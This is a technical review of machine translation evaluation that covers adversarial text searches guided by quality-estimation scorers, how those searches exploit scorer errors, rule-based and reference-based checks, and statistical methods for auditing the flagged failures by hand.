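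The 60% and 70% figures from these studies are not a reliable estimate of the precision of a search guided by quality estimation, because the tools make a limited set of changes and don't keep adjusting a text to get a stronger flag. The tools and quality estimation scorers also miss different errors. If a system translates a word wrongly in the same way every time, a consistency check won't detect the error, but a scorer may.

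### The 250 examples from the topic search

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed description of the errors that a scorer-guided search seems to have found. They used AutoMQM to mark errors in the translations of 250 texts from their topic search, probably 25 from each of the ten selected topics.

AutoMQM labelled 70.7% of the errors as major, 8.0% as critical and 21.3% as minor. Terminology accounted for 47.7% of the errors, accuracy for 42.3%, and style and fluency for the remaining 10%.

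A language model assigned all of these labels, so the errors they describe are only suspected. The most common type, at 47.6%, was a term "inappropriate for context". A strict model and a competent translator could easily disagree about that, as Bao and Carpuat's Spanish annotators disagreed with GPT-5.2 about reasonable word choices. Some of the errors are certainly real, such as the electric battery in the legal text, but we can't infer from a few clear cases how many of the others are.

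The 70.7% figure is the share of marked errors that AutoMQM rated major. It would not be the search's precision even if every label were correct, because translations with no errors don't affect it. The share would be about the same if AutoMQM had found one major error in each of 71 translations, one error of another severity in each of 29 others, and no errors in 900 more.

Judging by GEMBA's own scores, many of the translations were probably acceptable. The fourth-hardest topic had a difficulty of 21.2, so its translations averaged about 79 out of 100. The prompt describes a score of 80 as "very good", with only minor style issues, and 60 as "fair", with some inaccuracies or fluency problems. Some translations could still be very bad despite this average, but the search evidently selected topics with many texts that the systems could translate well.

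Xu and colleagues argue that the errors reflect real weaknesses because the systems have different error profiles. In Ukrainian, accuracy errors made up 53.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 37.6% of Gemma 3's, while Gemma 3 had a larger share of fluency and style errors. This difference is decent evidence that AutoMQM was responding to the translations and not just to the English texts. But it doesn't show that the labels are right, since a model can also misjudge two systems in different ways.

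They also conclude that Gemini is more prone than Gemma to errors that change the meaning. The percentages can't support this without each model's total number of errors. If AutoMQM marked 100 errors for Gemma and 50 for Gemini, Gemma would have about 38 accuracy errors and Gemini 27, despite Gemini's higher percentage.

The large share of terminology errors may also reflect the topics more than machine translation in general. The five hardest topics were all legal, and legal texts depend heavily on exact terms. Xu and colleagues see the result as a sign that modern systems have largely solved fluency. They may be right, but a search that ends up on topics such as leasehold estates and removal jurisdiction would probably find mostly terminology errors either way.

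## Can a reference translation or a written rule confirm a failure?

AutoMQM's labels and GEMBA's scores both come from models, so neither can confirm that a translation is wrong. A reference translation adds a person's knowledge of the text by giving an example of a correct translation, and a written rule does so by describing one particular mistake.

### When the old reference still applies

A search that edits an existing text may already have a reference translation of the original. Suppose the original is "The court upheld the fishing ban" and its German reference is "Das Gericht bestätigte das Fangverbot". If the search replaces "upheld" with "confirmed", the reference is still correct, and a translation that differs greatly from it is worth checking.

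If the search replaces "upheld" with "overturned", it reverses the ruling, so someone has to write a new reference translation. The old one would penalize a system that correctly writes "Das Gericht hob das Fangverbot auf" and give a perfect score to one that wrongly keeps "bestätigte".

The recent searches mostly fall into the second group. Zouhar and colleagues give an example where MT-breaker changed "Another one has been found!" to "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" ATO and the GRPO rewriter also change the meaning of many texts, and the passages in the topic search never had references.

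### Preserving the source, breaking the translation

Well before the current searches, Michel, Li and colleagues proposed in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) that an attack should preserve the source's meaning and destroy the translation's. Otherwise, they point out, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial".

Let $x$ be the original text, $\hat{x}$ the edited text and $y$ the reference, and let $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ be the system's translations of the two texts. The damage to the translation is the relative fall in its similarity to the reference:

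$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\right)$$

The attack succeeds if

$$s_{\text{src}}(x,\hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$$

where $s_{\text{src}}$ is the similarity between the two source texts, from 0 to 1. This is the same as requiring $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, so the translation has to lose more than the source did. In one example, jumbled letters in three words of a French sentence left it 81% similar to the original, but the English translation collapsed into ".. de plus." and its score fell by 84%. The total is 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65.

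The formula works with any measure of similarity, so Michel and colleagues tested three against human judgement. Raters compared 900 pairs of French sentences, each an original and its edited version, and 1,200 pairs of English sentences, each a reference and a translation. They scored each pair from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and well formed). METEOR, one of the three measures, gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems as well as exact word matches.

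| Correlation with human ratings | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French originals and edits | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English references and translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best, although its lead over METEOR in English was small enough to be chance. Even its 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

Michel and colleagues compared attacks on older neural translation systems, using chrF for both halves of the formula. Against one French-to-English system, replacing words freely damaged the translations slightly more than swapping letters inside words (a fall of 25.6% against 23.6%). But free replacement also changed the source much more. Its total was 1.00, compared with 1.10 for swapped letters, so its apparent advantage came from changing the sentence's meaning.

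One of their examples of an unsuccessful attack shows how badly the automatic version can go wrong. The system correctly translated "C'était en Juillet 1969" as "This was in July 1969." After the attack swapped letters in two words, the output was "This is. in 1969." The translation had lost the month, but the damage measured by chrF was zero. The reference was "This is from July, 1969", so the broken output gained as much from matching "This is" as it lost by dropping "July".

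### An attack trained against references

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to attack translation systems in this way. The model went through a sentence from left to right, either keeping each token or swapping it for a similar one. A second model classified whether the edited source still matched the original reference. The attacker received a reward at each step while the two were classified as matching, and a final reward based on how far the translation's BLEU score had fallen.

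The attack lowered a Chinese-to-English system's BLEU from 44.1 to 35.5. People then compared a random 10% of the edited texts with the originals on the same scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means that the key information is the same but details differ, and 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal. The average was 3.79 for this system and between 3.73 and 3.95 across all the systems tested. Zou and colleagues describe the attacks as preserving meaning, which is roughly fair, but with an average below 4, quite a few details may have changed.

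Random noise lowered BLEU by about the same amount, to 34.4, with an average similarity of only 1.45. The old reference mostly no longer applied after random noise, so the similar BLEU scores don't show equal damage.

Nobody rated the translations. The evidence that they got worse is the drop in BLEU and a few printed examples, though the examples are clear. One Chinese sentence is about voters choosing the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. The trained attacker only wrote some numbers differently and changed a counting word, and the system produced "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". An older gradient-based attack instead changed 16 candidates to six and "president" to "foreign minister". The system translated both changes faithfully, and this lowered its BLEU score.

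Both studies are now history, since the translation systems they attacked are long out of date.

### What a new reference leaves open

Commissioning a new reference solves the problem of validity but not the others. Zou and colleagues print four references for a Chinese sentence about someone in custody in Yemen. One calls the person "the perpetrator", which implies guilt, while two say "the suspect". The fourth leaves out Yemen. A metric that used any one of these as the standard could penalise a good translation.

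A search can game a metric that uses references too, but Jon and Bojar found that this happened much less often when COMET had a reference than when it had none.

Some texts have no single correct translation. In the sentence "We looked for a match", "match" could mean something to light a fire with or a game, and many languages use different words for the two. A translator has to guess, and a system that guesses differently has not failed. Other texts barely mean anything, including many of the MT-breaker texts that professional translators left blank.

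### The Last Translation Benchmark

The example about the match comes from the instructions for the Last Translation Benchmark, which tells its contributors to avoid such sentences. Zouhar and colleagues collected its first version between May and September 2026. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and 95% of them are texts, averaging 20 words. People write or find the examples themselves:

1. A contributor enters a text and a correct translation of it.
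2. Up to ten systems translate the text, and the contributor looks for mistakes that they have in common.
3. The contributor writes one or more rules that a correct translation must satisfy.
4. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks every translation against every rule. The contributor's own translation must pass, and at most two of the automatic ones may.
5. Another contributor who is fluent in both languages approves the example or returns it with comments.

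The reviewer also has to judge whether an expert translator with the same text could pass, and whether the mistakes would matter to a reader. Contributors needed about ten attempts on average to produce a valid example.

One of the English texts is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for "nurse", *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the record holders are presumably men. The contributor's rule is that the translation should not use *sestra* or a similar word, because it implies that the nurses are women.

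A language model that fails to work out the nurses' sex when translating the sentence will probably fail again when rating the translation. If it is given the rule, it only has to check for a feminine noun, which is much easier than translating the sentence. A general-purpose scorer has no such advantage over the translator, which is a serious weakness when the two are similar models.

The rule covers only this one point, so the contributor's translation passes even though it loses the exact profession. It avoids the problem by using *zdravotníci*, which means something closer to "health workers".

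### How current systems did

The table shows results for the 911 texts that Zouhar and colleagues selected for comparing systems. Gemma 4, an open model, checked the rules. Twenty-two human annotators rated 317 of the benchmark's examples from 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them. The last two columns are quality estimation scores, with MetricX rescaled so that higher is better.

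| Translator | Passes all rules | People, without rules | People, with rules | MetricX | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 99.1% | 81.4 | 90.8 | 78.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 77.0 | 68.1 | 81.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | not rated | not rated | 81.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 61.1 | 51.2 | 80.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 63.7 | 52.4 | 82.3 | 66.5 |
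| Gemma 4 | 12.0% | 57.7 | 45.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 52.9 | 39.5 | 82.6 | 67.0 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 | 82.8 | 69.8 |

CometKiwi and MetricX rank these translators in almost the reverse of the order people did. They score Google Translate highest, though people rated it worst, and the contributors lowest, though people rated them best. This is probably because the benchmark is full of idioms and words with several meanings, and a literal translation of an idiom looks accurate to a scorer because it stays close to the source, while a correct translation may share hardly any words with the source.

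Contributors chose these texts to make systems fail, so the reversal probably wouldn't appear on ordinary texts. But a search for low scores also looks for unusual texts. On texts like these, a search guided by CometKiwi would tend to miss the real failures and could flag some of the best translations.

The pass rates are low partly because of how the benchmark works. If at most two of ten systems may pass each example, their pass rates can't add up to more than 200%, however good the systems are. With Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the rules, the ten rates add up to about 109%. Zouhar and colleagues also picked the 911 texts partly for their difficulty. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, so the 43.7% doesn't measure how often Gemini translates ordinary texts correctly. The examples were also hard for 19 other systems that contributors never saw, the best of which, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed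 21.0%. Systems released since then may well do better.

### Do the rules agree with people?

Annotators rated seven translators, which form 21 pairs. The rules put 20 of those pairs in the same order as the annotators did, all except Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. That gives a rank correlation of 0.905, compared with 0.349 for language models that rate translations without rules and an average of 0.162 for standard metrics. That average combines metrics that use a reference translation, which rank the translators roughly as people do, with two that don't use one and match people's rankings less well.

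This is good evidence that the rules rank systems correctly, but weaker evidence about any single translation. Zouhar and colleagues don't report how often a rule's result for one translation matches a person's judgment. Fluent speakers who hadn't seen the rules gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 77.0, which counts as "good" on their scale, although more than half of its translations fail a rule. They must have missed some of the failures or considered them minor.

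Once annotators saw the rules, their ratings of the machine translations fell by 9 to 13 points, and their ratings of the contributors' translations rose by 9. The annotators may have noticed mistakes they had missed before, or deferred to the person who wrote the rule. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors sometimes disagree about which parts of a text matter. An experiment that gave some annotators deliberately irrelevant rules could distinguish between these explanations.

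False alarms seem to be rare with a good checker. Gemma 4 failed 0.9% of the contributors' translations and Qwen 3.7 Plus failed 0.2%, but GPT-5.4 Mini failed 8.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite failed 10.0%. These rates are probably a little low, because every contributor's translation had already passed the same rules with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker. Other correct translations might fail more often.

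Such a low false alarm rate would greatly improve precision. In the earlier example, where 2% of a system's translations are faulty, cutting the rate from 10% to 1% would raise precision from 14% to 62%.

### Giving the rules to the translator

Zouhar and colleagues also put the rules into the translation prompt, to test whether the systems couldn't translate correctly or had just missed the difficulty. In a third condition, each system wrote its own rules before translating.

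| Rules in the prompt | Passes all rules | MetricX, no reference | MetricX, with reference | CometKiwi | COMET, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 81.7 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| The system's own | 13.0% | 81.1 | 78.4 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| The contributor's | 89.8% | 79.7 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 80.6 |

(The paper's own table seems to have the headings of the two COMET columns swapped. The order here matches its main results.)

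The systems could usually translate the texts once they knew what to look for. Some of this success is trivial, since a rule may name the right word. But the translations also moved closer to the contributors' references, according to the two metrics that use a reference. Scores from the two metrics that don't use one fell as the translations improved. A reference therefore helps confirm a failure on these texts, even if it isn't the only correct translation.

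The rules that systems wrote for themselves helped very little. To write a useful rule, a model has to identify the trap, and a model that identifies the trap will often translate the text correctly without the rule.

This makes it hard to attach rules automatically to the output of a search. One of MT-breaker's German runs produced a text about a pilot preparing for a "checkride", a practical flying test. The translation system rendered the word as *Prüfungsfahrt*, which suggests a driving test. The next round's translation used the same word, and the Gemini scorer gave that translation 95 out of 100. A rule that the test must involve flying would make the mistake easy to catch, but someone who knows what a checkride is has to write the rule.

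Zouhar and colleagues give no overall rejection rate for contributors' submissions, but say that reviewers typically rejected those written by language models because the rules were too generic or missed the main difficulty. The closest figure comes from an experiment in which a language model adapted 100 accepted examples to five new target languages, rewriting the rules and the correct translation. Automatic checks kept 48% of the results. People then accepted 64.1% of those, rejected 29.4% and were unsure about the rest, so only about 31% of all the adapted examples passed both checks. The most common reason for rejection was a bad rule. For example, a Hindi example about the right word for a maternal uncle is pointless in German, which has only one word for an uncle.

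### Are the searches' texts too unnatural?

Zouhar and colleagues present the benchmark partly as an alternative to automatic searches. They write that texts from such searches are "often unnatural and do not reflect real translation use cases", and cite all four studies discussed here. This is partly self-criticism, since Vilém Zouhar, the benchmark's first author, also co-wrote all four.

Zouhar and colleagues had answered the objection a year earlier in the MT-breaker paper. They accept that the texts are unlike what users normally write and say this is intentional. Most ordinary texts are easy, so finding a system's worst performance requires looking at rare and difficult ones.

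That is a good defence of rare texts, but not of unnatural ones. A passage about moving a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one is rare, but lawyers write such passages and need accurate translations of them. MT-breaker's version of a text about camp cooking includes "Fire, no cap. Let's get this bread. It's bussin'." Each phrase is real slang, but hardly anyone would string them together like this when talking about camp cooking. Good grammar doesn't make a text natural either. The texts that MT-breaker wrote without a seed scored slightly higher for grammar than the seed texts (94.2 against 92.3), but by far the lowest for naturalness.

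The criticism fits the topic search least well, because its passages come from web pages. Xu and colleagues also argue against collections written by experts, which they say soon become too easy as developers improve their systems on them. The benchmark addresses this by continually accepting new examples and updating the systems that those examples have to defeat. It is too early to tell whether contributors can keep finding examples that defeat the updated systems.

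The benchmark isn't entirely natural either. One example requires translating an English sentence without vowels, "Thr r nl 4 lft", into a German sentence without vowels. Zouhar and colleagues admit that contributors sometimes treated the task as a game, and 118 examples are labelled as meant to confuse the systems. The sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre record is also unusual, but a reader can understand it and say exactly what is wrong with the translation, which isn't true of "it was my cable to assist you today".

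## Which safeguards reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Writing a reference or a rule for every text takes a lot of human work, so most searches rely on safeguards that take less. These include checking the results with another scorer, averaging several scorers, restricting what the search can write, and stopping it early. Such measures can reduce gaming, but people still have to audit the reported failures to find out how many are real.

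### Checking with other scorers

The best test of held-out and combined metrics comes from a related task, choosing the best of many translations of one text. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro translate each text 128 times, in 14 language pairs, and used various metrics to pick one translation. A QE scorer can score each candidate directly. A metric that needs a reference can compare each candidate with the others and pick the one that matches them best, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. For comparison, Kovacs and colleagues also produced an ordinary translation without any metric.

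When the QE version of MetricX selected the translations, its average predicted error fell from 1.16 to 0.35. Scores on other neural metrics also improved, from 76.8 to 78.3 on a large CometKiwi model and from 82.3 to 84.4 on xCOMET, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 49.3. A developer who used CometKiwi or xCOMET as the held-out metric would have concluded that the translations had improved.

Human raters marked MQM errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. By this measure, translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than the ordinary ones. In several cases they were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics rated them significantly better.

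The best results came from ranking the 128 candidates by each of several neural and word-matching metrics, then picking the one with the best average rank. This method beat the ordinary translations overall and came first in five of the six language pairs. The table shows average error points by kind of text for English to German and Chinese to English.

| Texts | Ordinary translation | Chosen by MetricX (QE) | Chosen by CometKiwi | Chosen by the combination |
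|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.87 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 2.60 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

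The translations selected using CometKiwi had more errors than the ordinary translations in all seven rows. Those selected using the combination had fewer errors in five rows, but slightly more for news in both directions. Few of these differences are statistically significant individually, and only one person rated each translation.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that combining metrics helps because different metrics make different mistakes. In one Chinese text, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet. MetricX and xCOMET, both using the other candidates as references, picked a translation that says the item is out of stock, a 10-point error. CometKiwi and COMET scored that translation below the ordinary one, so a combination that includes them is less likely to choose it.

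### Why agreement can mislead

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which occurs when developers evaluate a system with the metric that shaped its output or with a related one. At WMT in 2024, one system used COMET to choose among its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

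Related metrics share mistakes partly because their developers train similar language models on the same human ratings. If those ratings include few good translations of long texts, for example, several metrics may learn to treat length as a sign of errors. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores. Some of that agreement arises because both metrics detect real differences in quality, but some may come from shared errors.

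A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that two scorers each have a correlation of $r$ with true quality, and that their errors have a correlation of $c$ with each other. The correlation between their scores is then

$$\rho = r^2 + (1-r^2)\,c$$

With $r = 0.4$ and unrelated errors, $\rho$ is 0.16. For $\rho$ to reach 0.75, $c$ has to be about 0.70. The table compares the two cases after a search has lowered the guiding score by three standard deviations.

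| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in the held-out score | 0.48 | 2.25 |
| Expected fall in true quality | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Correlation with true quality, average of two scorers | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with true quality, average of very many scorers | 1.00 | 0.46 |

With shared errors, the held-out score falls almost five times as far as with independent errors, although the translations are no worse. Adding more scorers of the same kind doesn't help much either. The 0.75 is a rough guide because it comes from metrics that use references, which may also correlate with human ratings more strongly than 0.4. But even with $r = 0.6$, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.61 to produce 0.75.

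Metrics can also share a bias because of how researchers test them. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that WMT's standard tests favour metrics that prioritise accurate meaning over fluency, and that developers who aim to do well on those tests carry the bias into their metrics.

Using different kinds of metric doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) inserted errors into reference translations and tested eight metrics, some neural and some based on matching words. None detected the wrong names. For QE, the clearest example is the length bias that Zhang and colleagues found in all six scorers they tested, both trained and prompted. A search that made its texts longer could lower all six scores at once.

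### What carries over to searches

Kovacs, Pombal and their colleagues selected translations for high scores, while the searches select source texts for low ones. In both cases, choosing by one scorer exaggerates the result on that scorer and on any others that share its mistakes.

The size of the effect may differ, however, because biases about the source text cancel out when a metric compares translations of the same text, but not when a search compares different source texts. Shared mistakes about length or vocabulary could therefore matter more in such a search.

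Every combination that people evaluated also included metrics that compare the candidates with one another. None used only QE scorers, as a search normally would. In the topic search, averaging MetricX and GEMBA prevented the visible gaming of MetricX but wasn't clearly better than GEMBA alone.

A second scorer needn't be expensive. Xu and colleagues put the cost of 20,000 requests at $104, including $15 for scoring, so another scorer at the same price would add about 14%. More importantly, averaging two scorers may make the search miss some real failures. If only one detects an error, the average may be too high for the search to select the text.

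Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. It trains a model to predict COMET's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations from systems that COMET didn't influence. The prediction then replaces COMET's score for the system that COMET influenced.

The main version of the correction scored 0.8278 for agreement with human comparisons of translation systems, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised the score from 0.678 to 0.685. It reached 0.851 when all the other metrics used references, but only 0.820 when they were all QE scorers, which is slightly worse than uncorrected COMET. This method therefore offers little to a search that has no references.

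### Limiting what the search can write

Enforcing a limit on fluency, length or meaning requires measuring that property, and a search can exploit errors in the measurement too. Suppose a grammar classifier wrongly accepts 1% of nonsensical texts. ATO generates about 3,200 candidates in each round. If they were all nonsense, about 32 would pass, and the search could choose the one with the lowest score.

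The limit can be added to the guiding score as a penalty or applied as a strict cutoff. If it is a penalty, a large enough fall in the guiding score can outweigh it, which is how the GRPO rewriter ended up with seven high-fives. A strict cutoff prevents this trade, but texts that the check misjudges can still get through.

ATO-TwoPhase seems to have gamed its perplexity check, since people found its English much worse than expected from its perplexity. ATO-Direct could use only whole words, which at least ruled out fragments such as "frontd", and people rated its grammar somewhat higher.

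The whole-word rule may have reduced the texts' real difficulty very little, since people rated the translations almost the same with and without it. The texts had seemed easier to translate under the rule because xCOMET fell by 0.07 with ATO-Direct and by 0.11 with ATO-TwoPhase.

Length is easy to measure exactly, and MT-breaker could probably have kept it fixed with little downside. Its rewrites averaged 39.6 words, compared with 33.3 for the seed texts. Based on Zhang and colleagues' results, that increase would explain less than half a point of the 10.4-point fall in MetricX. A length limit doesn't prevent repetition, though.

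Similarity to the original is harder to control. Zogaj and colleagues first tried a graded similarity reward, which kept the edits minimal and led the model to collapse into repetition earlier. They replaced it with a threshold, which gave the model more freedom but also allowed it to change the meaning.

Starting from existing texts has a clearer benefit. Zouhar and colleagues measured the variety of MT-breaker's results as well as their difficulty:

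| | Seed texts | MT-breaker from a seed text | MT-breaker without a seed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini score | 89.8 | 67.5 | 45.4 |
| Different topics | 247 | 262 | 148 |
| Different words | 1,566 | 2,082 | 1,532 |
| Variety of meaning, from an embedding model | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

With seed texts, the Gemini score fell only half as far and human annotators found about half as many extra errors, but the results covered as many topics as the originals. That may be worthwhile for a developer who wants to find different weaknesses. But seed texts help only if the search stays reasonably close to them, and ATO sometimes replaced nearly every word.

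Stopping a search early gives up some of the fall in the guiding score, but part of that fall may not reflect worse translations. Zogaj and colleagues stopped before their model collapsed, and Xu and colleagues suggest stopping once a held-out metric no longer improves. Both approaches depend on measurements that can be wrong. Checks for a particular fault, such as word alignment or a written rule, make gaming harder but miss other faults.

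### Auditing the results by hand

An audit can measure precision directly if people check a fair sample. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Define an error before anyone looks at the translations. "At least one major MQM error" would work, as long as the annotators have examples of what counts as major.
2. Draw a random sample from everything the search flagged. Choosing the most striking cases would make the search look more accurate than it is.
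3. Add a similar number of unflagged translations from the same search. These show how often the system makes errors that the scorer doesn't flag.
4. Shuffle all the translations and hide their scores. The unflagged cases should include rewritten texts, since annotators might otherwise recognise the flagged ones by their odd English.
5. Ask annotators to rate the source text before they see the translation. They should say whether it makes sense and whether someone might plausibly write it, then judge the translation separately.
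6. Have two annotators work independently and a third resolve their disagreements. Report how often the first two disagreed.

Rating the source separately lets the developer count real errors on natural texts apart from errors on strange ones. Zogaj et al. and Kalikman et al. both collected separate ratings, and Zogaj et al. also shuffled the versions. Zhang et al. had two professionals check pairs of translations without telling them which one counted as shorter. The professionals rejected 92 (about 5%) of the 1,851 pairs that had passed the automatic quality checks.

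Suppose an audit confirms errors in 30 of 50 flagged translations. The estimated precision is 60%, but another sample of 50 could easily give a different result. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the confirmed share, $n$ is the number checked, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $n = 50$, the interval is 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%, which is too wide to tell whether most flags are correct.

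To narrow it to about ±5 points, the developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 369$$

| Confirmed / checked | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 / 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 / 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 120 / 200 | 53% to 67% |
| 222 / 370 | 55% to 65% |

If the true share might be close to 50%, about 385 cases would be safer. Having two annotators check 370 flagged and 370 unflagged translations takes 1,480 judgements. At two minutes each, that is about 49 hours of work for one language pair, not counting the time needed to resolve disagreements.

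These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a search returns 25 texts from each of ten topics, and whether a translation has an error has a correlation of 0.2 within topics. For estimating how the search would do on other topics, the 250 texts then provide only as much information as

$$\frac{250}{1 + 24 \times 0.2} \approx 43$$

independent ones. Checking more texts about prisons and jails would add little, so it would be better to sample fewer texts from more topics.

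Automatic scores can reduce the amount of human work without replacing it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a small set of human ratings with a larger set of automatic ones to compare translation systems. The same method can estimate precision:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{unchecked}} - \bar a_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the share of errors that people confirmed, $\bar a$ is the share that an automatic judge flags, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the automatic results. Suppose people confirm errors in 60% of the checked cases, and the judge flags errors in 70% of those cases but only 60% of the unchecked ones. The checked sample then probably contained more errors than usual, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate drops from 60% to 55%.

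If many flagged cases remain unchecked, the share of human work saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and automatic judgements. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16%, which would reduce the cases people must check from 370 to about 310. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half. The correlation must be measured among the flagged cases, where it may be weaker because they all have low scores. The estimate is still unbiased for a fixed $\lambda$ and a random sample, even if the automatic judge makes the same mistakes as the scorer that guided the search.
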